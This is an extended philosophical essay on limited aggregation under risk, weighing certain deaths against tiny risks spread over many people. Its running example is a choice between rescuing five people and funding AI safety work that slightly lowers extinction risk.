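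Suppose a broken finger has a strength of 2. In Unfair Lottery, Ted's power to exclude is 99, so his claim excludes the broken fingers and we save him. In Fair Lottery, each entrant's power to exclude is 0.000001, so the broken fingers count, and their total strength of 198 million exceeds the entrants' total of 99. Francis thus accepts that we should prevent the broken fingers in Fair Lottery, even though somebody will almost certainly die.

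The theory handles two of Steuwer's three rescues well. Anne's claim excludes the sore throats when she has a 99% chance of being alive, but it can't exclude other people's chronic pain when that chance is one in a million. In *Anonymous Rescue*, the theory gives the same answer as Lazar's hybrids, because no passenger's claim is strong enough to exclude the small benefits.

Francis's theory also avoids some of the excessive caution of *ex post* views. For example, it allows Frick's Vaccine 2, since nobody has a claim against an option that improves their own prospects. Some philosophers argue that almost any act will eventually lead to someone's death through a long, unpredictable chain of effects. If that future victim had a strong claim, moderate benefits might never count. On Francis's theory they still count, because no such act greatly changes any particular person's prospects.

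One part of the theory seems to need revision. A claim's power to go on counting depends on the worst that might happen, and a sore throat might, very rarely, lead to a fatal infection. Taken literally, this gives everyone with a sore throat a power of 100 to go on counting. All the sore throats would then count against Anne's life at their full weight, and enough of them would outweigh it, the result limited aggregationists wanted to rule out. Francis could divide such a claim into parts, so that only the remote chance of death counts against Anne's life, and not the discomfort. If that chance were one in a billion, a billion sore throats would weigh as much as one death, which seems acceptable because they would involve one expected death.

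### The grant, the rescue and everyone's headache

The five people's claims set a threshold of 10. Each of the 8 billion claims to the grant has a power of 100 to go on counting, so they all count, and the grant wins by 800 to 500, or eight expected deaths to five. Francis gives identified victims no extra weight, mainly for simplicity, but allows that a more complicated version could.

The claims to the grant count against a certain death, but even a headache counts against them. If the money could cure headaches instead, curing just over 800,000 of them would be better than making the grant. The same headaches would not count at all against rescuing one of the five.

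These verdicts form a circle. The funder should prefer the grant to the rescue, a million headache cures to the grant, and the rescue to any number of headache cures. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses a similar circle against the belief that one death is worse than any number of headaches. According to Norcross, most of us think it better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. We also think it better that five million people run this risk than that a large enough number have a headache for a day. It seems to follow that one death is better than enough headaches, but Francis has to reject this inference. Limited aggregationists already have to accept circles of this kind when there is no risk, so rejecting it isn't a new problem for them, but it extends the circles to choices like the grant.

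The theory has more trouble when the funder must choose between rescuing the five, making the grant, and curing a headache for everyone on Earth. The five's claims exclude the headaches but not the tiny risks, so on a natural way of applying the theory, the funder should make the grant. Yet a headache cure is worth ten thousand times as much to each of the 8 billion as a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of death, and the five will die in either case. The funder would therefore make the grant even though everyone has reason to prefer the headache cure.

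Voorhoeve meant the analogy of the spare room to explain how an option that nobody takes can rule out another. It doesn't explain why the five's claims should rule out an option in favour of one that is worse for everybody, including the five. Francis claims only that we may do what is in each person's interest "at least in two-option cases", and this example shows why the theory needs that qualification.

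### Migraines and in-flight entertainment

Francis gives more attention to an objection from Horton about trivial harms. Suppose we can either save one Californian, who will be chosen at random to die, or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. If Texas has enough people, Francis's theory favours preventing the migraines. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to give a known person's life absolute priority over migraines but let migraines outweigh the life of someone we can't yet identify. Francis's theory also seems to give up much of the original belief that preventing a death matters more than preventing any number of trivial harms.

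Francis replies that the two deaths differ morally. A particular person who is certain to die has a strong complaint about being left without help, but no Californian has this complaint before the draw. Francis also appeals to the rule about individual claims. If only one Californian faced the same tiny chance of dying, the migraines would surely count, since otherwise it would be wrong to drive to a pharmacy for aspirin. By the rule, they must still count when everyone in California is at risk.

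To show that many people already see a difference, Francis uses the example of seat-back screens on aircraft. Making them pollutes the air, and by one estimate air pollution caused about 3.3 million deaths worldwide in 2015. The market for in-flight entertainment systems is worth $3 billion to $10 billion a year, or roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Francis admits that the true figure could be very different, but thinks it extremely plausible that at least one person has died as a result. Watching a film on a flight is a trivial benefit compared with a life, but it is far from obvious that we should stop making the screens.

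Suppose instead that the factories caused no air pollution but leaked into the water supply a chemical that was sure to kill several people a year, and that we knew who they were because they had a rare allergy. Francis thinks the case for stopping production is much more plausible here. If so, someone can believe that no number of trivial benefits outweighs an identified death without believing the same about statistical deaths. Norcross has used a similar example to argue that it was never intuitive that no number of trivial harms outweighs a death, and Francis's distinction would answer that argument too.

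However, the two cases differ in more than whether we know the victims. Air pollution comes from many sources, and nobody could trace a particular death to a film screen, whereas the chemical has one source and a clear effect. A better comparison would be a leak that killed several people a year at random. Many of us would want to stop that too, which suggests that we tolerate the pollution partly because it causes deaths so indirectly.

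### Giving up the rule

Francis accepts that some readers will still think we must prevent the random Californian's death, whatever the number of migraines. These readers could reject the rule about individual claims, which Francis calls the crux of the main arguments. They could then hold that the migraines count when one Californian has a tiny chance of dying but not when someone in California is sure to die.

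In Francis's view, this would give up the best explanation of what is wrong with full aggregation. A full aggregationist can argue that many headaches should count against a death because the sufferers' claims are together far stronger than the dying person's. The only reply Francis can see is that whether a headache counts depends on how that single headache compares with the death. Those who reject the rule need another explanation, and Francis leaves finding one as a "friendly challenge" to supporters of *ex post* views.

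The challenge seems easier to meet than Francis suggests. Lazar's principles break the rule, since whether someone's headache counts can depend on how many other people are at risk. But Lazar can answer the full aggregationist that a headache is too minor for anyone to demand a stranger's life to prevent it, so headaches never enter the sum. Otsuka can answer that many small risks may add up to a death that a real person will suffer, whereas headaches never add up to a death. On both views, whether a headache counts can depend on the number of people at risk of death, but not on the number of headaches.

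Frick's objection about Clara, the girl who takes the riskier vaccine, is harder for them to answer. It is difficult to see why someone who dies in Fair Lottery should have had a stronger claim than someone who dies as the only entrant, just because another person would probably have died otherwise.

### Where Francis and Curran disagree

Curran and Francis both think that remote risks of death should not stop us from pursuing smaller benefits. They disagree about whether such risks count when weighed against a death that is certain. In Arthur's choice, each of the hundred million people threatened by an AI catastrophe has a claim of strength 0.00005 to have the research funded. On Francis's theory, all of these claims count and add up to 5,000, compared with 1,000 for the ten patients, so Arthur should fund the research. Curran thinks that none of them counts and that Arthur should treat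 the patients.

With the three kinds of strength, Francis can answer one of Curran's arguments for discounting claims before testing their relevance. Curran thinks that if we tested first, the islander's remote risk of death would stop us from opening the new flight path. But that follows only if a claim strong enough to count against a death must also be strong enough to exclude the travellers' claims. On Francis's theory, the islander's claim has very little power to exclude, so the travellers' claims count and we may open the route. The hundred million claims to AI research can still count against the patients' claims.

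The Sacrifice Test is a bigger problem for Francis. Harry must run a tiny risk to save the choking child, and Curran infers that Harry's claim to avoid the risk is irrelevant. Francis has to say that Harry's claim counts but is far too weak to outweigh the child's. But then we could explain Harry's duty to put up with a headache in the same way, without treating the headache as irrelevant. Francis therefore needs a further reason why failing the test makes a headache irrelevant but not a small risk.

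Respect might supply one, though Francis and Curran disagree about whether weighing small risks against a death is an insult. Francis also draws on Voorhoeve's idea that we should consider the choice from each claimant's point of view. Francis uses this idea to decide how to refer to the people at risk when everyone has the same information. But from her own point of view, each of the 8 billion faces a loss she could not permissibly refuse to bear for a stranger, which seems to favour Curran.

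Curran's position also has drawbacks. On the *ex ante* reading, we would have to let the eight hundred New Yorkers die to save Ted. On the *ex post* reading that Curran describes, we could save them, because we know that eight hundred people will die. But if all eight million would live or die together, each New Yorker's claim would stop counting, even though she would have just as much to lose and the same chance of losing it. On this reading, Curran must therefore reject the rule about individual claims and let a claim's relevance depend on how one person's luck is connected with other people's.

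Francis and Curran both appeal to the separateness of persons. Francis takes it to mean that we may not consider the number or fate of the people beside someone when deciding whether her claim counts. Curran asks whether a total matches harm that we can expect real people to suffer. Someone could think Curran's question is a good one to ask about totals and still doubt that it should determine whether Joanna's claim counts at all.

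Curran wondered whether any moral theory could both protect the man on the railway track and permit work on catastrophic risks. Francis's theory does both, because the man's claim excludes the passengers' claims, while small risks of catastrophe count even against certain death. But when nobody faces a high risk of death, the delays count again. If being late is as bad as a headache, a funder who could either make the grant or get a million passengers to work on time should help the passengers.

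## Limits on the value of trivial benefits, and cut-offs for tiny probabilities

Francis and Lazar both decide which claims count before adding them up, and on both views enough headaches can outweigh the grant. We could instead drop the test for relevance, give lives priority in the values we assign to outcomes, and choose by ordinary expected value.

The simplest way to do this is to treat a death as infinitely worse than a headache. No number of headaches can then outweigh a certain death. But a billionth of an infinite loss is still infinite, so no number of headaches can outweigh a one-in-a-billion chance of death either. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warned that theories that give death this absolute priority could become absurdly demanding. Anyone following one would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move", in Shelly Kagan's words, quoted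 in *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022).

Infinite values also make it impossible to distinguish large risks from small ones by expected loss. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines that would each cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and one in 10 million chance, respectively, of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously give the safest, but if a death is infinitely bad, all three have the same infinite expected loss and the doctor may give any of them.

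Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, solves this part of the problem by giving every outcome two finite scores, one for deaths and one for lesser harms. We compare the options by expected deaths first and consider lesser harms only to break a tie. On this view, the doctor should give the safest medicine, and the funder should make the grant because it averts more expected deaths than the rescue. But expected deaths are hardly ever exactly tied, so headaches would hardly ever matter. If driving to the pharmacy had a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone, we would have to stay at home, however many headaches the painkillers would cure.

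### A limit on what headaches can add up to

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue that we can keep the priority of lives and still use orthodox expected utility theory, with one finite number for each outcome. They propose that each further headache adds less than the one before, so that the total approaches a limit and never exceeds the value of a life. In Smith's illustration, one headache counts as -1, two as -1.5, three as -1.75 and so on, while a death counts as -2. Each headache adds half as much as the last, so the total never reaches -2.

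With these numbers, headaches can't outweigh a certain death, but seven of them can outweigh a 99% chance of death, since that chance has an expected value of -1.98 and the headaches total about -1.984. On this view, we should therefore let someone run a 99% risk of death to spare seven people a headache. To avoid this, we have to set the limit for headaches well below the value of a life. If L is the value of a life and B is the limit, enough headaches can outweigh a chance of death only when that chance is smaller than B/L.

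On the invented scale, L is 100 and one headache is 0.001. Suppose B is 10, so that headaches can never outweigh a chance of death of 10% or more. One formula with the right shape is:

value of curing *n* headaches = 10 × (1 − 0.9999ⁿ)

A thousand cures are then worth about 0.95, slightly less than the 1 given by simple addition. A million are worth almost exactly 10 instead of 1,000, and further cures add practically nothing.

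A one-in-a-billion risk to one person is worth L divided by a billion, or 0.0000001. This is far below B, and curing a single headache outweighs it. If lives simply add up, the value of removing the risk grows with the number of people who face it, while the value of the headaches stays below 10:

| People facing a one-in-a-billion risk | Value of removing it | Headache cures needed to outweigh it |
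|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 1 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1,054 |
| 50 million | 5 | 6,932 |
| 8 billion | 800 | No number is enough |

The grant is worth 8L, so no number of headache cures can outweigh it. On Francis's theory, just over 800,000 cures would outweigh it. The limit also removes the cycle in Francis's verdicts, because the grant is worth 800, the rescue 500 and any number of headache cures less than 10, and a ranking by value can't be cyclic.

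This approach also handles well the three rescues that Steuwer used against *ex post* views. Rescuing Anne is worth 99 when she is almost certainly alive, which no number of sore throats can match, and almost nothing when only a miracle could have saved her. A mission to the sinking ship is worth 50 whoever the survivor is, so we should send it as long as the total value of small benefits to other people has a limit below 50.

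But a limit on how much headaches can count doesn't stop small chances of death from adding up. The grant still beats the rescue by 800 to 500, as it does under full aggregation. Someone who objects to that result would also have to limit the value of lives.

### If lives do not simply add up

Suppose each further life saved is worth slightly less than the one before, and the total can't exceed 1,000 times the value of a single life, or 100,000 on the invented scale. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone is then worth at most 0.0001, a tenth of the value of curing one headache. The rescue is worth about 499, far more than the grant.

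If the 8 billion risks were separate, however, the grant would save about eight people, and the first eight lives have nearly their full value. By a formula like the one for headaches, the grant would be worth about 797 and beat the rescue. So a limit on the value of lives produces Curran's distinction between separate and all-or-nothing risks without any test of relevance.

This has a serious drawback. By the same formula, the first 10,000 deaths account for more than 99.99% of the greatest possible loss, so killing 10,000 people would be almost as bad as killing everybody. Raising the limit would make this less extreme, but the grant beats the rescue only if saving everyone alive is worth more than about five billion times as much as saving one person, which is close to saying that lives add up.

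The value of headaches was limited to keep their total below the value of a life, and there is no similar reason to limit the value of lives unless something else takes priority over them. One might still want a limit to avoid chasing tiny chances of enormous benefits. But Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory gives up any sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one. A timid theory passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Adding up lives without limit is reckless, though preferring to avert eight expected deaths rather than five is a very mild case.

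### Which headaches count towards the limit?

Smith's main objection is that the approach values some people's well-being more than others'. In his example, the first headache counts for four times as much as the third. A defender could reply that no particular person comes third, since each of the three adds the same amount given that the other two have headaches. That is true, but the value of curing one person's headache still depends on how many strangers have one.

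Suppose you could drive to the pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, with a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone on the way. The risk has a disvalue of 0.00001 and curing the headache has a value of 0.001, so you may go. Suppose also that 50,000 people in another country have headaches that nobody can cure. If we include them in the total, your friend's headache is the 50,001st, and curing it is worth only about 0.000007, which is less than the disvalue of the risk. You should therefore stay at home because of people your choice doesn't affect. Since far more than 50,000 people have a headache at any given time, you should presumably never go.

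Barrington argues that this kind of problem is hard to avoid because, given some modest further assumptions, superiority and separability are incompatible. Superiority is the view that some amount of one good, such as saved lives, is better than any amount of another, such as cured headaches. Separability is the principle that when we compare two outcomes, we may ignore everyone whose welfare and existence are the same in both. Lee-Stronach's two scores satisfy both principles, since a headache always adds the same amount to its own score. But they are incompatible with the assumption that lets us drive to the pharmacy, which is that a small enough chance of death can be no worse than a headache.

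The natural remedy is to count only the headaches that a given choice would affect. Lee-Stronach shows that the answer then depends on what we treat as one choice. In his example, a donor with $1,000 can cure 10,000 headaches or buy mosquito nets that have a 1% chance of saving a life. Saving a life is worth 10 units, so the nets are worth 0.1. Curing the headaches is worth about 5, so the donor should cure them. Then the donor unexpectedly receives another $1,000. If the first 10,000 cures count towards the limit, the next 10,000 are worth about 0.001, and the donor should buy nets. If they don't count, the donor should cure headaches again.

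If earlier cures never count, the donor would do more good by giving the $1,000 in monthly instalments than by giving it all at once, because each instalment would start again from the first headache, whose cure is worth the most. But if earlier cures always count, there seems to be no reason to count only the donor's own, and every headache that anyone has ever cured would make today's cures worth less. Lee-Stronach finds both answers unacceptable.

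Lee-Stronach's own proposal draws on Voorhoeve's idea of competing claims. The value of curing headaches is limited only when it competes with saving a life. Earlier cures count toward this limit as long as the same person's life is at stake, because that person can complain of being passed over repeatedly. When somebody else's life is at stake, the count starts afresh. The proposal, which Lee-Stronach presents only as a sketch, explains the donor's case fairly well. But it makes the value of a cure depend on who else needs help and on what we have done for them before. We would again have to work out which claims compete, and part of the appeal of using ordinary expected value was that we wouldn't need to.

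Pains of intermediate severity also raise a problem. Suppose that a thousand migraines outweigh one life, and that ten billion headaches outweigh a thousand migraines. On a single scale of value, ten billion headaches must then outweigh a life, which the limit rules out. A defender of the limit has to reject one of the first two comparisons. Even in a long series of pains, each only slightly worse than the last, there must be a point where some number of the worse pains cannot be outweighed by any number of the slightly milder ones. Lee-Stronach admits that it seems dogmatic to insist on such a sharp break.

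In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) conclude that infinite priority is untenable, and that limiting the value of trivial things looks more promising but creates "myriad problems". The objections about headaches weaken the claim that no number of headaches could outweigh the grant, but they don't affect the choice between the grant and the rescue, where only deaths are at stake.

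### Ignoring what is too improbable

Ignoring remote chances of death also stops them from dominating every decision. Lee-Stronach combines this approach with the two separate scores. For example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, which would please passengers but might kill pedestrians. A higher limit would almost certainly make pedestrians more careful, but there is a 0.1% chance that it wouldn't, with a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 1. Under the present limit, pedestrians have a 45% chance of being careless, with a loss of 2, so the expected loss is 0.9. Since safety has absolute priority, the official has to keep the present limit, which has the lower expected loss, however much passengers would enjoy a higher one.

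Lee-Stronach would let the official leave out any possibility that is far less likely than the most likely alternative, for instance less than one ninety-ninth as likely. The official may then ignore the 0.1% chance and raise the limit. Lee-Stronach answers the worry that any such cut-off is arbitrary by saying that it should vary with the situation. The right cut-off is whichever one would lead to the best expected results if we followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available. For example, officials would probably make public safety worse if they investigated every far-fetched conspiracy theory.

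This is a sensible reason for a busy official to ignore far-fetched possibilities, but a poor reason to ignore the grant's chance of success. Each time a funder ignored a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people, eight more people would die in expectation. A rule that accounts for the stakes would therefore need a much lower cut-off for the grant than for a speed limit. In practice, a funder might still ignore such figures because nobody can reliably tell one chance in a billion from one in a trillion, but in the grant case we stipulated that the figure is correct.

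Cut-offs also make our decisions depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. In one of Smith's examples, you can give a friend with a headache one pill from a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills. Ten are deadly and the rest are painkillers. Suppose you may ignore any chance below one in 5 million. The chance of picking any particular deadly pill is one in 10 million, so if you consider the deadly pills one by one, you may ignore them all and hand over a pill. If you consider them together, the chance of poisoning your friend is one in a million, which is too high to ignore.

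Barrington uses a pair of cases to show why it doesn't work to group together all the possibilities that are equally bad. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and each ignores chances below 0.3%. If it went astray, Boris's missile would kill 100 civilians. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, killing either 99 people or 101, with a 0.2% chance of each. Under this grouping, Boris has to take the danger into account and cancel the test, while Doris may ignore both possibilities and go ahead, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

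If we kept dividing the possibilities, we could end up ignoring everything that might happen. Lee-Stronach rules this out by comparing each possibility with the most likely one, which we therefore never ignore. But Smith shows that dividing the other possibilities more finely can still change which of them we ignore.

The same thing could happen with AI. A 0.01% chance of extinction might be the sum of a thousand different ways in which AI could kill everyone, each with a probability of one in 10 million. With a cut-off of one in a million, we would ignore these risks if we considered each separately, but not if we considered them together. Lee-Stronach suggests that for a danger that threatens a whole population equally, such as a nuclear disaster, an official may care only about the overall chance that it happens. That seems the right way to describe extinction too, since everyone loses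 the same thing whatever the cause.

Smith's own solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, however probable they are. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as tampered brakes. But if you pick a pill at random from a pile that contains ten deadly ones, picking a deadly one needs no special explanation, and neither does picking a particular deadly one. Dividing up the possibilities therefore doesn't change which outcomes we may ignore. On this view, whether we may ignore extinction from AI would depend on the precautions in place. A catastrophe would need a special explanation if developers had a reliable way to control their systems, but it might not if they released powerful systems without one.

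### The catastrophe or the difference the grant makes

For the grant, we have to decide which probability to compare with the cut-off. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if the funder does nothing, and we ignore chances below one in a million.

| What we compare with the cut-off | Probability | What the funder should do |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the grant makes the difference | One in a billion | Rescue the five |
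| The chance that AI kills everyone | 10% | Make the grant |

The first row follows if we divide the possibilities by what the grant would achieve. AI will either spare us with or without the grant, kill everyone with or without it, or kill everyone only if the funder doesn't make it. The last possibility has a probability of one in a billion, so we leave it out, and the grant then appears to achieve nothing.

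The second row follows if we apply the cut-off to the probability of extinction under each option, which is 10% without the grant and 9.9999999% with it. Both probabilities are far above the cut-off, so we keep both and compare the options in the ordinary way. The grant averts eight expected deaths, while the rescue averts about 4.5 because there is a 10% chance that AI will later kill the five people rescued.

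Smith sets up his decisions in the second way, listing each act's possible outcomes and their probabilities. Lee-Stronach does the same in the speed limit example, where the official's choice changes how likely pedestrians are to be careless. So neither cut-off would stop a funder from making the grant if extinction is a serious possibility. The usual reason for a cut-off also supports the second way. We ignore conspiracy theories because they are far-fetched, and a small change in the probability of something that may well happen isn't far-fetched.

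Ignoring the small chance would have very implausible results. Barrington points out that people who treat a possibility as having no chance become indifferent to how bad it would be, and won't take any bet on it. A funder who ignored the one-in-a-billion chance would have no reason to make the grant even if it cost a penny and nobody needed rescuing. The funder would also see no difference between a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone and the same chance of saving one person.

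Suppose two medicines work equally well, but one has a 1% chance of killing each patient and the other has a chance that is higher by one in a billion. We could reasonably ignore the difference when treating a single patient. But if all 8 billion people need the medicine, choosing the more dangerous one would kill about eight more people, and it would be wrong to ignore those deaths just because the difference in risk for each patient is so small.

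If we instead apply the cut-off to the catastrophe, the funder's decision can depend far too much on the starting risk. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and the grant lowers the chance of extinction from just above it to just below. The funder ignores the remaining risk, so the grant seems to remove the whole risk and avert about 8,000 expected deaths rather than eight. If the chance had started slightly below the cut-off, the grant would have seemed worthless.

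## One grant, a series of grants and a whole programme

The figure of one in a billion depends on how much spending we treat as a single act. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion dollars of work on AI safety would lower the probability of extinction by one in a thousand, and that every dollar contributes equally. A thousand-dollar grant would then lower it by one in a billion. Someone with forty years left would gain about two weeks of expected life from the whole programme and 1.3 seconds from the grant. On the invented scale, each person has a claim of 0.1 to the programme, as strong as a claim to be spared a hundred headaches. Yet the programme consists of a million such grants, and each gives everyone a weaker claim than a claim to be spared one headache.

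If each grant competes with the rescue of five people, the programme competes with the rescue of five million. It would avert eight million expected deaths, so the ratio is still eight to five and a full aggregationist would give the same answer as before. Some of the other procedures are less consistent:

| How we decide | One grant or five rescues | A million grants or five million rescues |
|---|---|---|
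| Discount each claim, then test it | The rescues | The rescues |
| Lazar's Hybrid I | The rescue of the five | The programme |
| Test claims inside each state, then discount | The grant | The programme |
| Francis's theory | The grant | The programme |

Under Hybrid I, people who need rescue lose their protection once the other side faces enough expected deaths. If a thousand is enough, as supposed earlier, a funder who decides on 125 grants at once should make them and leave 625 people without rescue.

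If we discount first, even the programme gives each person a claim only a hundredth as strong as the threshold requires. The claims would start to count at about $100 billion of spending if each extra dollar kept having the same effect, which it surely wouldn't.

### The risk and the reduction

These comparisons depend on how much the work lowers the risk, but most published estimates concern the size of the risk itself. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% or 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people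 with a record of accurate predictions about world events, was 0.38%. Both sets of answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and the survey question included some outcomes in which people survive.

The starting risk only sets an upper limit on how much safety work can reduce it. If the risk is 5%, no programme can lower it by more than five percentage points, but one programme might lower it by one point or almost nothing.

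Estimates of the reduction rely more on guesswork. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), began with a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century, which they considered conservative, and supposed that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. That is a reduction of one in 100,000, a hundredth of the reduction stipulated here. At that rate, lowering the risk by one in a billion would cost $100,000 rather than $1,000. Rethink Priorities' figure for the reduction, one in ten thousand, lies between the two. Neither estimate comes from measuring what past safety work achieved, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this, since we can't observe the catastrophes it prevented.

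### Helping the same people each time

In practice, a funder with a thousand dollars can rarely save five people who would otherwise certainly die. Most rival uses of the money, such as preventing malaria, also lower many people's risk a little. Suppose that $1,000 spent on bed nets protects 400 people and lowers each one's risk of death by one in 2,000. (These numbers are invented too.) The nets then avert a fifth of an expected death, while the same money spent on AI safety averts eight. The claims compare as follows:

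| Amount spent | People protected by nets | Each person's claim to a net | Each of the 8 billion people's claim to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.0000001 |
| $50 million | 20 million | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| $1 billion | 400 million | 0.05 | 0.1 |

More money for nets protects more people without strengthening anyone's claim, whereas more money for AI safety slightly strengthens the claim of each of the same 8 billion people. If we discount first and keep the threshold at one tenth, a funder with $1,000 should buy nets. At $50 million, the claims to AI safety become strong enough to count, and they far outweigh the claims to nets. A foundation with $50 million should therefore fund AI safety, but if it split into two foundations with $25 million each, both should buy nets.

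A defender could say that this is right, because each person has more at stake in a larger decision. Each person does have less at stake in either half's decision than in the undivided foundation's. But if both halves buy nets, each of the 8 billion people misses out on the same total benefit as if the undivided foundation had bought nets.

The blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) endorses the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument about this kind of repetition. Suppose we think we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. If we keep choosing this way, we can make everyone worse off. In a community of a million people who each receive the year once, everyone gains a year but misses almost a million minutes, or about 1.9 years, so each person ends up with almost eleven months less than if we had always given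 out the minutes.

The post concludes that this makes the preference for the single large benefit indefensible, but that seems too quick, because the argument works only when people take turns bearing the losses. Most of the 8 billion will never be among the five who need rescue, and the five can't make up their loss from later grants, because they will be dead. So the argument gives the five no reason of their own to accept the grant. It works better against the foundation that splits in two, since the people who miss out on the benefits of AI safety are the same in both decisions.

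### A billion antidotes

Dougherty's puzzle concerns small risks to different people. In his main case, someone has swallowed a poison that will cause a headache and then death. You can bring one of two antidotes. The Reliable Antidote is certain to save the victim's life but won't help with the headache. The Chancy Antidote has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, but otherwise it will save the victim's life and help with the headache. It seems you may bring the Chancy Antidote, just as you may drive a friend to the airport to save her a trip on the subway, or serve her raw fish because she likes it.

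Suppose that this happens every day with a different victim. If you may bring the Chancy Antidote to Smith, you may also bring it to Roberts tomorrow, and so on for any number of people. After ten billion victims, the chance that at least one has died is better than 99.99%. In a long enough series, about one person in every billion is nearly certain to die, while the others are cured of their headaches. So you may make this result nearly certain. But if it is wrong to bring about a result, it is surely wrong to make it nearly certain. You may therefore cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save somebody's life, which limited aggregationists deny.

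Norcross's similar argument depends on ranking outcomes as better or worse, and many opponents of aggregation reject that way of thinking about morality. Dougherty therefore uses only claims about what we may do. He argues that these claims are inconsistent, but doesn't say which one we should give up.

One natural response is that we may take such a risk occasionally but not billions of times. Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that we shouldn't ignore a tiny chance when it affects very many people or when we take it very many times: "These large numbers roughly cancel out the smallness of the chance." Dougherty thinks this is a mistake when the risks are independent. Suppose you leave home on Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on. Whether you should go back depends on the danger and inconvenience that day, not on whether you went back last week. So if the risk isn't worth taking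 every day for a lifetime, it isn't worth taking on Tuesday either.

Earlier choices do matter when they change the size of the risk. In another of his cases, children are leaving a sinking ship. A small, fast lifeboat has a one-in-100-million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and the chance doubles with each additional child, reaching one in 25 million with three. If one in 30 million is the most we may risk to spare a child several uncomfortable hours, Vicky may board unless Timmy and Sammy are both already aboard.

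AI safety work could resemble the lifeboat. If a method for controlling AI systems works only once several research groups have each finished their part, the final grant may lower the risk far more than the first. A funder would then need to know about the other grants even to judge this one. But if every dollar contributes equally, as stipulated, the other grants don't affect what this one achieves.

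A defender of the *ex ante* reading can also reply that the Chancy Antidote is in each victim's interest when you bring it, whereas leaving a known person to die to cure other people's headaches is not in that person's interest. Dougherty objects with a case in which a billion people have taken the poison and a roulette wheel will deliver the antidotes. You can load the wheel with a billion vials that save everyone but cure no headaches, or with 999,999,999 vials of an antidote that also cures headaches. If curing a headache is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death, the second option gives everyone better prospects. Yet it seems plainly wrong to choose it, since somebody is then sure to die.

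Lazar acknowledges that some people who think about public policy don't share this reaction. He also accepts that we may sometimes begin a series of small risks that will probably kill somebody. But leaving out the vial looks worse than building a road, perhaps because making one more vial would obviously save a life.

Dougherty suspects that we may be bad at judging both large numbers and small risks. Imagining a million people feels to him much like imagining a billion, and a one-in-a-billion risk feels like no risk at all. Psychologists have also found that people tend to approve of what they already do, which may make everyday risks seem more acceptable than they are. Because the grant involves a tiny risk and more people than we can imagine, our first reaction to it is probably unreliable on both counts.

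### A corridor of buttons

Horton uses repetition to argue for full aggregation. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates the argument without the villain who appears in Horton's version. Wu's cases involve "a zillion" people, but a billion is enough here:

- *One Headache.* You can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody else will die.
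- *All at Once.* On your left are a billion people with headaches, and on your right are a billion others. If you snap your fingers, you cure all the headaches, but one person on the right, chosen at random, will die.
- *Corridor.* You walk between a billion rooms on the left and a billion on the right. At each pair of rooms is a button. Pressing it cures a headache on the left and gives the person on the right one ticket in a lottery with a billion tickets. After you have passed all the rooms, a machine draws a ticket and kills whoever holds it.

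Most limited aggregationists would say that you may snap in One Headache but not in All at Once. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Pressing any one button in Corridor has the same effects as snapping in One Headache, so you may press it.
2. If you may press each button, you may press all of them.
3. Pressing all of them cures a billion headaches and kills one random person, which is exactly what snapping does in All at Once.
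4. So you may snap in All at Once.

This contradicts what most limited aggregationists believe. Perhaps you are even required to cure the single headache, as you might be required to drive to the pharmacy for someone in pain. Then you would seem to be required to press every button, and so to let somebody die to cure a billion headaches.

The Chancy Antidote benefits the person who runs the risk, so one can defend it as in that person's interest. This defence is unavailable in the corridor case, because nobody on the right of the corridor gains anything. But people who measure claims *ex ante* can escape the contradiction by denying that you must refrain in All at Once. Each person on the right has a claim of only 0.0000001, which is too weak to exclude anyone's headache. Francis also accepts this result, and defends it by distinguishing identified from statistical deaths. So the argument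 is most troubling for those who want to protect an unknown victim from any number of headaches but still allow driving to the pharmacy.

### The same problem without risk

Wu shows that a similar conflict arises when nothing is uncertain. Suppose that limited aggregation requires us to save twenty arms rather than one life, twenty fingers rather than one arm, and one life rather than any number of fingers. A rescuer has to choose between two groups on each of three days:

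| Day | First group | Second group | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | Second |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | Second |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | Second |

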